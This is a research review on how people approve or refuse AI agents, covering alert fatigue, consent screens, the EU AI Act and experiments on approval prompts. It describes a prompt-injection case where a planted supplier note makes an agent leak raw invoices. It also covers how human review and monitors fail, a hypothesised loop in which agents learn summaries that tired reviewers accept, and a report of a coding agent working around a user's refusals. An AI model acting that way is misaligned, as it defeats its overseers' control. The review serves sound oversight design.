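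Typing and swiping held up better, but participants used them only for minutes, and a host may use the same meeting software for years. The median time to complete a swipe fell from 37 seconds to under five. Most of that drop came from people learning what to do, but with enough practice they might also learn to swipe without reading. The test of randomly changing warnings lasted much longer. At the end, those warnings still worked much better than the fixed ones, although students in both groups had become less careful.

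Some redesigns depend less on sustained attention. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which researchers at Google and the University of Pennsylvania used graphics to promote the safer choice. Many more people took it, although few understood the threat. The effect might well last longer than that of a colour change, since people can follow the suggestion without reading the text. But this approach works only if the designer knows which choice is right, and the maker of a meeting program doesn't know whether a particular notetaker is welcome.

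Specific wording can help people who do read warnings. According to a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, people ignored a general warning that a page might harm their computer but paid attention to one that described malware stealing their bank details. A similar warning for a notetaker would name the company that will store the recording, instead of giving a general reminder of risk as Teams does now.

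### When one answer is easier

Studies of cookie banners, which ask website visitors to agree to tracking, provide much evidence on what happens when one answer takes less effort. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, tested consent dialogs on 150 university students in two countries. Those who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than the control group. These students also remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more often.

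Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie banners they saw. Even when the banners had no manipulative design, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Of the manipulative designs, hiding the options behind an extra click had the largest effect. The draft is preliminary, but participants browsed as they normally would, which avoids some of the problems of a laboratory experiment.

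Repetition doesn't always lead people to say yes. Engedy, Porter and colleagues (2021) report in *"Shhh...be Quiet!"* that notification requests made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome, and that desktop users granted only 10% of them. Most websites' notifications offer people little, and refusing them has almost no downside. People who see a prompt constantly seem to settle on whichever answer gets rid of it with the least trouble, which for these prompts is usually a refusal.

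### Requests to admit an agent

A host probably habituates faster when she sees more similar-looking requests. If she lost attention at the same rate as the students with the fixed warning, her odds of refusing an unwelcome bot would halve in about five weeks if she met one bot every working day, or in about a week if she met five a day. These estimates are rough, because refusing a client's notetaker is a different decision from rejecting an unknown app, and longer gaps between requests would restore some attention.

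Meeting software could ask the host for approval less often by remembering her answer for a whole series of weekly meetings, much as Firefox remembered trusted sites. The host would then have more attention for new requests, but a bot she admitted by mistake would come back every week.

The request's appearance should also vary with the risk. Random changes hold attention for a while, but they give the host no information about the bot. A program could keep a plain format for bots the host has admitted before and use a distinct one when the vendor is new or nobody in the meeting has claimed the bot. This would make the host's habit of approving requests fairly safe in routine cases and interrupt it in unusual ones. The approach fails if the program misjudges the risk, since a host who trusts the plain format will probably look less closely at a bot wrongly shown in it.

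Meeting software could require the host of a confidential meeting to type the name of the company that will receive the recording before she can admit the bot. This would be annoying several times a day but might be worth the trouble once a month. It would not help a host who admits a client's bot out of politeness.

Meet hides the command to admit a flagged bot in a menu, while Zoom's "Admit All" button lets in everyone who is waiting. Evidence from cookie banners suggests that Meet hosts will refuse more bots and Zoom hosts will admit more, even if neither group looks at them carefully. A fairer request would make admitting and refusing equally easy and keep the bot out until the host chose. Hosts could still click without reading, but the layout would no longer favour one answer, so their refusals would be better evidence of what they thought about the bot.

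## Alert fatigue, rare threats and rubber-stamping

Redesigning a prompt can slow habituation, but it helps little if the gatekeeper has more requests than she can assess, if unwelcome agents are so rare that she has stopped expecting one, or if refusing would cause her more trouble than approving. Much of the evidence on these problems comes from hospitals, visual-search laboratories and studies of people working with automation.

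### Too many alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when a drug may interact with another or when the patient may be allergic to it. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. In one of the studies, the rate rose from about 50% to 75% over five years.

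Doctors overrode alerts mainly because too few were useful. Many were irrelevant or minor, or had appeared before. In one survey, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding drug-interaction alerts without checking them. Marking some alerts as more serious had mixed results, according to van der Sijs. In one study, doctors overrode 27% of high-level overdose alerts and 53% of low-level ones, but in another, doctors overrode 89% of high-level interaction alerts and 85% of low-level ones.

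Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes of alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City, including almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders they received. Clinicians who averaged one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

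A drop of this size can cancel out the benefit of adding reminders. Suppose a clinician who gets one reminder per visit accepts 30% of them, and each further reminder per visit cuts that rate by 30%. Over 100 visits, she would accept 30 reminders at one per visit, 42 at two and 44 at three, but only 41 at four. This calculation assumes that the extra reminders cause the drop, which the study could not establish because clinicians who get more reminders may also differ in other ways.

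The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders also showed no general decline over time, although a decline would be expected if clinicians were growing used to them. Only acceptance of a flu-vaccine reminder peaked early and then dropped, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which response rates to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Still, their results suggest that getting too many alerts at once can make people less responsive, even if they have not grown used to any particular one.

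If the same is true of meetings, a host with one bot in each of ten calls may cope better than a host with six bots waiting to join a single call. The timing of the request probably matters too, because a host opening a meeting has something else to do. Doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. One explained, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal."

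### When overriding is correct

A high override rate does not prove that doctors are careless. In two of the studies that van der Sijs and her co-authors reviewed, 36.5% and 39% of the alerts were false positives. In one of these studies, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of the doctors' decisions to override valid alerts. A valid alert can, for example, flag a drug interaction that the doctor already knows about and plans to monitor.

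Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found much less consistent results across 23 studies. Depending on the study, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Each study had its own criteria, so differences in reviewers' standards may explain some of this variation.

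Some alerts appear at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that asked doctors to verify a patient's medication list and went off if they started before the pharmacists had finished their part. A doctor who dismissed it might have been paying full attention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore recommends monitoring the reasons for overrides and what happens to patients afterwards, not just the override rate.

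Admission rates are just as ambiguous, since a careful host who meets mostly welcome bots will also admit nearly all of them.

Doctors often have better grounds for overriding an alert than hosts have for admitting an unfamiliar notetaker, because they know more about the patient than the software does. A host usually knows less than she needs to, since nobody has told her where the recording will go. If her approval is correct, that is more likely to be luck unless she discussed the bot with its sponsor beforehand.

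### Missing what almost never appears

Even people who are trying hard to find something are more likely to miss it if it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

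A person searching an image has to decide when to stop and report that nothing is there. After a long run of empty images, she stops sooner and may never look directly at a target that is present. She may also require stronger evidence before she reports one. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* that rarity changed how much evidence people required, but not their ability to distinguish targets from other objects. This effect differs from habituation because it can occur even when each image is new and the searcher is willing to find the target.

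Some misses may be slips, because people get used to pressing the "nothing there" button and do it too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) later found that people still frequently missed some types of rare target even when they could correct themselves. An undo button would help a host who admitted a bot by reflex and noticed at once, but not one who never realised anything was wrong.

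Airport screeners face the same problem, since very few bags contain a weapon. Many airports use software that adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The screener then learns that the threat was artificial. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback when they miss one, which they would rarely get with a real weapon.

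The 2007 experiments give this approach some support. Brief practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold for reporting them when targets became rare again. But people who report threats more readily also raise more false alarms. A host who receives many artificial requests might start refusing bots that everyone wants.

Suppose a host gets 100 bot requests a year and, on average, one is from an unwelcome bot. If her company added one planted test a month, she would have reason to refuse 13 of 112 requests, or about one in nine. That might be enough to keep her checking carefully, provided the tests resembled requests she could realistically identify as unwelcome.

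However, an X-ray shows the weapon if there is one, while a join request may contain nothing that distinguishes an unwelcome bot from a welcome one. If so, looking longer would not help. The low-prevalence effect applies more directly when reviewers have a lot of material to search, as when Wikipedia editors examine a bot's trial edits or a maintainer reads a long code change.

### Trusting the label

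Software often gives the gatekeeper an assessment of an entrant before she decides. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of people using automated systems and decision aids. Automation bias led people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the system had not flagged. It affected experts as well as beginners, and training or instructions did not prevent it. People monitored automation less well mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, as they usually do when someone is starting a meeting.

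Experience can teach people both to ignore a machine's alerts and to trust machines too much. Doctors, who override most of their alerts, learn that most don't matter, and users of a generally reliable system learn that they can get by without checking it. In a meeting lobby, both habits lead the host to let the bot in.

A second reviewer would be of limited help, since Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. Two hosts who rely on the same label will tend to make the same mistake. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the system's recommendation. Someone could apply this to admission by deciding before the call which outside tools are acceptable, then checking the list of bots against that decision. This is easy to do for a planned board meeting, but few people would do it for a quick call.

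### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are generally unable to do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising the use of flawed or controversial algorithms. An official can defend the algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and that person may take the blame when something goes wrong.

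Suppose a company allows outside notetakers into its board meetings with the host's approval, but would ban them if it knew that hosts could not screen them reliably. Hosts refuse 40% of the unwelcome notetakers. The refusals in the log make the check appear to work, but the other 60% get in. A well-enforced ban would have kept them all out.

An imperfect check is better than none if the company would have let the notetakers in anyway. Green's objection is therefore strongest where human approval is the organisation's reason for allowing the agent at all.

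Others reply that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz and colleagues stress that overseers need the competence to do the job and a reason to do it well, an account that Mitchell and colleagues adopt for the design of reviewers' jobs. On this view, Green's evidence of failure would be a reason to improve the job instead of abandoning it. But an organisation can easily describe a good reviewer without providing one. Green wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. This seems right for admission checks too, at least where a mistake would be serious. A company should test whether hosts screen outside agents before it opens confidential meetings to those agents.

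### The cost of saying no

A notetaker in the lobby usually belongs to somebody the host knows. She can admit it and start the meeting, or refuse it and perhaps have to explain herself while everyone waits. Any harm may appear only months later, perhaps when the other side in a lawsuit asks for the transcript, and by then few people will remember who let the bot in.

The host's incentives can therefore differ from her organisation's. Suppose 5% of notetakers are unwelcome and each of these costs the company an average of $10,000. Admitting an unknown notetaker then has an expected cost of $500, so if refusing it would cost $100 in lost time and missing notes, the company would want the host to refuse. But suppose the host would find refusing awkward enough to pay $100 to avoid it, and would be blamed for only one in 20 harmful admissions. Even if the blame were as bad for her as the $10,000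 loss is for the company, her expected cost of admitting the notetaker would be only $25, so she could let it in even if she understood the risk perfectly.

The organisation can change this calculation by making approval harder or refusal easier. A Shanghai hospital's prescription system made approval harder. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed 123,914 prescriptions that the system had flagged in 2024. The alert level determined what a doctor had to do to issue a flagged prescription.

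| Alert level | To issue the prescription unchanged | Flagged prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | The doctor did not have to do anything more | 0.99% |
| Warning | The doctor had to give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | The rules did not allow it | 96.91% |

The hospital did not assign prescriptions to these levels at random, so the kind of problem may explain part of the difference. Still, the reminders, which doctors could ignore without effort, stopped almost no prescriptions. Having to write a reason may have made some doctors reconsider, or changing the prescription may just have been easier. When doctors gave a reason, the hospital stopped only 3.06% of the prescriptions.

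Pharmacists were supposed to review some of these reasons, but the system gave them 30 seconds. If a pharmacist did not answer in time, the prescription could go ahead. Time ran out for 295 of the 1,384 prescriptions sent to a pharmacist, and the hospital issued 221 of those. Doctors could also reject a pharmacist's disapproval by giving a reason. They rejected 60 of 220 disapprovals, and all but two of those prescriptions went ahead.

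The meeting lobbies of Teams, Google Meet and Zoom are stricter in this respect, because a bot stays out of the meeting if nobody responds. Ignoring a bot may be the easiest way for a host to refuse it, since she can start the meeting without announcing a decision. However, the bot's owner may soon ask why it has not joined.

### How oversight can weaken the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that overseeing agents can weaken the skills that oversight requires. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". As a system takes over more of the work, the operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, so she is least prepared when she has to step in.

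Agents add to the problem by producing plans and intermediate results faster than people can review them. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as relying on an agent's plan to predict what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Poor oversight may also affect how agents develop. If a company trains its system to treat approvals as success, the system may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop but do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent. A notetaker company that counted admissions as success could create a simpler loop by rewording its bot's requests until more hosts accepted them, whether or not the hosts understood what they were accepting.

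The position paper contains no new experiment, and much of its evidence is about people who use AI for their own work. A team that admits a notetaker could get out of the habit of taking its own notes, which would make the bot harder to refuse. It is less clear that admitting one notetaker makes a host worse at judging the next.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough to keep up with the technology. Their reply is stronger for long coding sessions than for lobbies, where a host makes one decision at a time and could learn if somebody told her how her past decisions turned out.

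### Rotation, separate reviewers and planted errors

The paper's remedies for fatigue include enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and sharing long periods of oversight among several reviewers. These should help a moderator who handles agents' applications all day, but they would do much less for a host who admits a client's bot out of politeness, because a replacement host would feel the same pressure to be polite to the client.

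Separating roles deals with that problem more directly. Mitchell and colleagues propose that the reviewer should not benefit when the AI's output is approved. A company could have its security office decide whether to admit outside notetakers. Members of Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group do something similar when they assess someone else's bot.

A separate reviewer can have the opposite bias. The security office may get the blame for a leak but lose nothing when a useful tool stays out, so refusing is often its safest choice. An organisation that separates the roles should also count how many acceptable agents the reviewer refuses, and let sponsors appeal.

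Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in an agent's output. If reviewers miss them, the organisation can give them a break, move them to other work or retrain them. It can also watch for signs that review has become superficial, such as reviewers taking less and less time while approving the same share of requests. That pattern is only a clue, since people also get faster with experience. But managers could use the monitoring data to judge employees' performance, and reviewers who know that speed counts against them may leave a request open for a minute without reading it.

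Several of these remedies do not depend on the reviewer noticing that her judgement is slipping. A scheduled rotation, for example, happens whether or not she feels tired. But users may dislike measures that make them rely less on AI, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Companies that sell agents also have little reason to add such measures unless customers or regulators insist.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

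The European Union's AI Act will require effective human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, monitor them, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop them safely. The oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

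The article names automation bias and says that overseers must be able to "remain aware" of this tendency to rely too much on a system. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on providers and not adequately addressing how a system's design and context of use cause the bias. A provider can explain automation bias in a manual, but it has little control over how many requests a customer's employee must answer.

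The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from features such as their faces. At least two people with suitable competence, training and authority must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities may be exempt where this requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Separate confirmation is better than having one person countersign another's decision, although both people could still trust the system too readily.

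None of this applies yet. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some uses in recruitment and education. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

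Even after these dates, Article 14 will probably not cover a notetaker that only transcribes meetings. It could cover an agent that evaluates job candidates during an interview. But the article is about people who oversee a system for the organisation using it. If a guest brings such an agent to another company's meeting, the overseer would normally work for the guest's company, and the article would give no oversight powers to the host who has to decide whether to let the agent in.

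## Confirmation prompts and how people answer agents' requests

An employee who wants to connect an AI agent to her company's Microsoft workspace normally sees a consent screen the first time she signs in to the agent's app. If she accepts, Microsoft records her consent and usually does not ask again, so the agent can keep its access for years.

### What a consent screen shows

According to Microsoft, the app's developer supplies the name and logo on the screen, and Microsoft doesn't check that the developer owns either. If the publisher has proved its identity through Microsoft's partner programme, the screen shows the publisher's name with a blue "verified" badge. Otherwise it shows "Unverified" instead of a name. The badge gives the employee better evidence of who made the app than a host gets from a name in a meeting lobby, but it doesn't mean anyone has tested what the app does. A separate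 certification logo marks apps that have passed a review of their security and compliance practices.

The list of permissions is probably the most useful part of the prompt because it shows which data the app could reach, though the employee has to expand each entry to read the full description. But the list doesn't show what the app will do with that access, which she also needs to know. For example, an agent that drafts replies to her email needs permission to read her mailbox, and that permission is the same whether the agent reads one conversation a day or copies ten years of messages to its maker's servers.

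Her mailbox also contains messages from colleagues, clients and perhaps job applicants. The screen doesn't mention these people, and they get no prompt.

### User consent and administrator consent

The employee's consent covers only her own account. An administrator can consent for the whole organisation, and then nobody else there sees a prompt for that app unless it requests new permissions. Some permissions let an app access data across the organisation with no user signed in, according to Microsoft's *Manage consent to applications and evaluate consent requests*.

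On the ordinary consent screen, senior administrators see an extra checkbox that extends their consent to everyone in the company. It is off by default, so clicking "Accept" alone doesn't approve the app for everyone. Microsoft advises administrators to refuse unless they are confident they understand who controls the app and why it requests the permissions.

If the organisation has turned the feature on, an employee who isn't allowed to consent to an app can ask an administrator to approve it. The request must include a written justification, so the administrator learns what the app is for, which the consent screen doesn't show. The administrator also has no personal need for the app, but may know little about the employee's work or whose data the app would access.

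Microsoft has been moving these decisions from employees to administrators. In June 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that outside apps would by default need an administrator's consent to access files and sites. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* extended this to email and Teams content that autumn, for organisations that use Microsoft's default policy. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced even tighter rules for email data but left existing consents in place. An agent that an employee admitted under the old rules could therefore keep its access, even if she couldn't admit it today.

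Microsoft blocks AI agents in particular from receiving many of the most powerful permissions, and neither users nor administrators can consent to an exception. This protects the workspace even if nobody reads the consent screen. But an organisation can create agents from a template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint, and new agents can inherit the blueprint's permissions without another prompt, so whoever sets it up may also be admitting agents created later.

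### The Salesforce thefts of 2025

One approval of this kind can expose a company's customer data, as attacks in 2025 showed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes callers who posed as IT support and persuaded employees to connect a malicious app to their company's Salesforce account, where many businesses keep customer records. The criminals used the app to steal data, and some victims received extortion demands months later. According to Fortune (2025), Google said at least 20 companies were breached. The trade publication Salesforce Ben listed Adidas, Chanel and Workday among the reported targets. The criminals also stole Google's contact details and related notes for small and medium businesses.

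In every case Google observed, the attackers manipulated people rather than exploiting a flaw in Salesforce. The apps were ordinary software, not AI agents, but an outside agent would need similar approval to access a company's customer data.

The employees approved a request that someone they took for a colleague had just told them to accept, so habituation is a poor explanation. A more noticeable warning might have made a few of them hesitate, but the caller was still on the line to reassure them. The app's name was little help, since the attackers sometimes chose one that fitted their story. Google doesn't report how many employees hung up, so we can't infer from the thefts how often people refuse such requests.

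Salesforce responded in September 2025 by stopping most employees from connecting apps that no administrator had installed for the company, according to its *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025). A new permission lets trusted users still approve uninstalled apps for themselves, and Salesforce advises administrators to grant it sparingly. People who had already authorised an app could generally keep using it, unless it relied on one particular sign-in method. Since spring 2026, Salesforce has also restricted the creation of new connected apps, according to its *Connected Apps*.

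The new rule is in effect an allowlist. It should work well against a caller who reaches a random employee, because the employee can no longer approve the app even if she believes the caller. Callers can fool administrators too, and Google warns that attackers increasingly target IT support staff. But there are far fewer administrators to train, and an employee who has to ask one for help involves a second person who hasn't been listening to the caller.

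### One dangerous command

A skilled liar had pressured the Salesforce employees. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether people refuse a dangerous request when nobody pressures them to accept it.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts as they worked. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The change affected only what the tester saw, so the dangerous command never ran.

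The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a program that reviews actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. There were 800 commands that the classifier blocked and a tester approved, and only six that a tester refused and the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

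| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The people were not much use as a backup to the classifier, because they refused only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The odds of refusal therefore halved about twice, falling to roughly a quarter. Vance and colleagues' students lost caution at a similar rate with the fixed warning, with their caution halving about every 26 warnings. The comparison is rough because the students saw their warnings over three weeks and Anthropic's last group, at 50 or more prompts, has no upper limit.

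Anthropic doesn't say how long each session lasted or whether it randomly chose when the dangerous prompt would appear. If the timing wasn't random, the drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers got that far, since those who clicked through prompts without reading them would have reached the fiftieth sooner. The classifier blocked about the same share early and late, so the later commands don't seem to have been harder to recognise. Given the earlier research, I expect fatigue explains some of the drop, but the experiment can't show how much.

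The test setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. But the code wasn't theirs, so a tester could have noticed the command and approved it anyway because it could only damage a test environment. Anthropic doesn't report asking testers whether they had noticed it. A developer whose own files were at risk might do better, although she would also have a deadline and more confidence in the tool.

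Anthropic was promoting its own classifier, which targets destructive commands, so the choice of test commands may have favoured it. Its article does not report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused, which a full comparison would need. Willison accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through auto mode. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, especially those about attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

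These objections matter more for the 89% than for the 13.6%. Even if twice as many testers would have refused the command on their own computers, nearly three quarters would still have approved it.

### When people expect a threat

People do much better when they are looking for danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over about 409,000 decisions, the average player caught 66.3% of the threats. Players knew to expect threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats, so they had good reason to suspect each one.

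Players also refused many harmless commands, blocking one routine clean-up command 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The game's developer says it isn't an academic study, and people who choose to play a game about security are hardly typical. But the results suggest that the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment isn't a limit on what people can recognise.

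Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands and 35.0% of those that went beyond the task, such as reading stored passwords. The most frequently missed command looked like routine project work but ran a script with a harmful step. The game displayed that step just above the prompt, and 64.7% of players still approved the command.

### Commands and plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the approval fatigue behind such figures, and Salerno and colleagues cite a rate of 93% from Anthropic's reporting. The prompts may have changed too, for instance as users wrote more allow-rules, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show that users became less careful. Most requests are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

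The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do, usually before it starts, so a user can judge it against what she wanted. Rejecting it may save her an hour of work in the wrong direction, whereas rejecting a single command interrupts work she has already agreed to, and she often can't see what difference the rejection would make.

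The gap is good evidence that people still read some of what the agent shows them. It is weaker evidence that they would spot a dangerous plan, since many of the rejected plans presumably just weren't what the user wanted.

### The invoice example

Some requests look harmless however carefully a person reads them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

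The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent has permission to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. But the file contains the individual invoices, so sending it would break the user's rule. She can find this out only by connecting the request to something the agent did several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests:

- A plain prompt briefly describes the action. In the invoice case, approving it would be quite reasonable.
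- A detailed prompt adds the exact tool, file and recipient, none of which looks wrong.
- A log adds the user's original instruction and lists the agent's steps in order. One entry shows that the agent selected raw rows, but the reviewer has to work out that they ended up in the attachment.
- A "ledger" contains the same facts as the log but connects them. Just above the buttons, it states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it. The reviewer still has to decide whether this breaks the rule.

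Eighty volunteers took part, 20 for each design. Each made 12 decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's rules, for 960 decisions in total.

| Design | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

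The approval rate for unsafe requests was 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the plain prompt. People approved only slightly fewer legitimate requests, so they weren't just refusing everything. Most of the improvement came with the extra information in the log, which accounted for 22.5 points, and connecting the facts added the other 8.3. After statistical adjustment, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Connecting the facts may well help, but a study of this size can't rule out that it makes no difference.

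The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved seven of 30 such requests with either design. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

Better decisions also took longer. Someone who answered 50 prompts a day would spend about 14 minutes at the plain prompt's median time and 28 minutes at the ledger's. Participants found the ledger and the log much more demanding than the plain prompt, even with only 12 requests to answer. Half of those requests were unsafe, which would keep most people alert. A person who sees one unsafe request a month might soon stop reading the ledger too.

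The statements in the study were also always correct. In a separate test, the monitoring program that supplies them detected 107 of 120 violations. If it missed one in real use, the reviewer would see a clear, confidently worded summary that left out the important fact, and she might trust it more than a plain prompt.

### Why people approve

Of the 107 software practitioners who answered the questions about permissions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. These are self-reports, and Anthropic's results suggest that people read requests carefully less often than they think.

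The interviewees gave mostly practical reasons. One said that reading everything would defeat the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described a three-hour deadline that left no time to read anything. Several paid less attention when the agent was working in a controlled environment, which is sensible if the environment does contain the damage.

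People also use rules of thumb to decide which requests deserve attention. In the survey, 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they hadn't expected. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access. But 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same about email or other personal information. People can act quite differently from what they say. In Yan's experiment, most of the overreaching actions that went ahead under user-written rules did so because a person approved them.

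Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking but carried on working. The interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals. A user who objects only to a specific action wants the agent to find a harmless alternative, but a user who means to rule out the whole approach needs a way to say so. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between these two kinds of refusal.

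### Prompts that people cannot interpret

Sometimes even a careful reader has no chance. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that had flaws which could let this happen. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give them enough information to decide. (Some reports involved both.)

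In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense line of code to check whether the file existed, make the replacement and search the result. It also included an option to stop asking about that type of edit. The edit was harmless, but someone who couldn't read the code would have had to guess whether it was. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

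The 105 reports don't show how often prompts fail, because people publish a report when something has gone wrong, not when a prompt made them stop in time. Most of the cases also had other causes, including mistakes by the model and weak safeguards in the software around it. But the reports show that some users face a choice between approving requests they don't understand and turning the prompts off.

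Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work on a protected copy of the files, so that the user can review the changes before they take effect. The user then makes one decision about the results instead of guessing what each command will do. This doesn't work for reading, because nobody can take back a password or private document once the agent's maker has received it. Their system therefore asks for permission before the agent opens sensitive files.

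### From actions to entry

None of these experiments asked people to admit an agent to a shared space. Distraction, repetition and delayed harm seem likely to make people approve carelessly there too, and someone admitting an agent knows less about what it will do than someone reading a command before approving it.

Fatigue should be less of a problem for gatekeepers, because they usually see fewer requests. For a host who meets two bots a week, the 17% refusal rate from early in Anthropic's sessions is a better comparison than the 5% rate from the end. But 17% is still low, which suggests cutting the number of requests would not be enough by itself.

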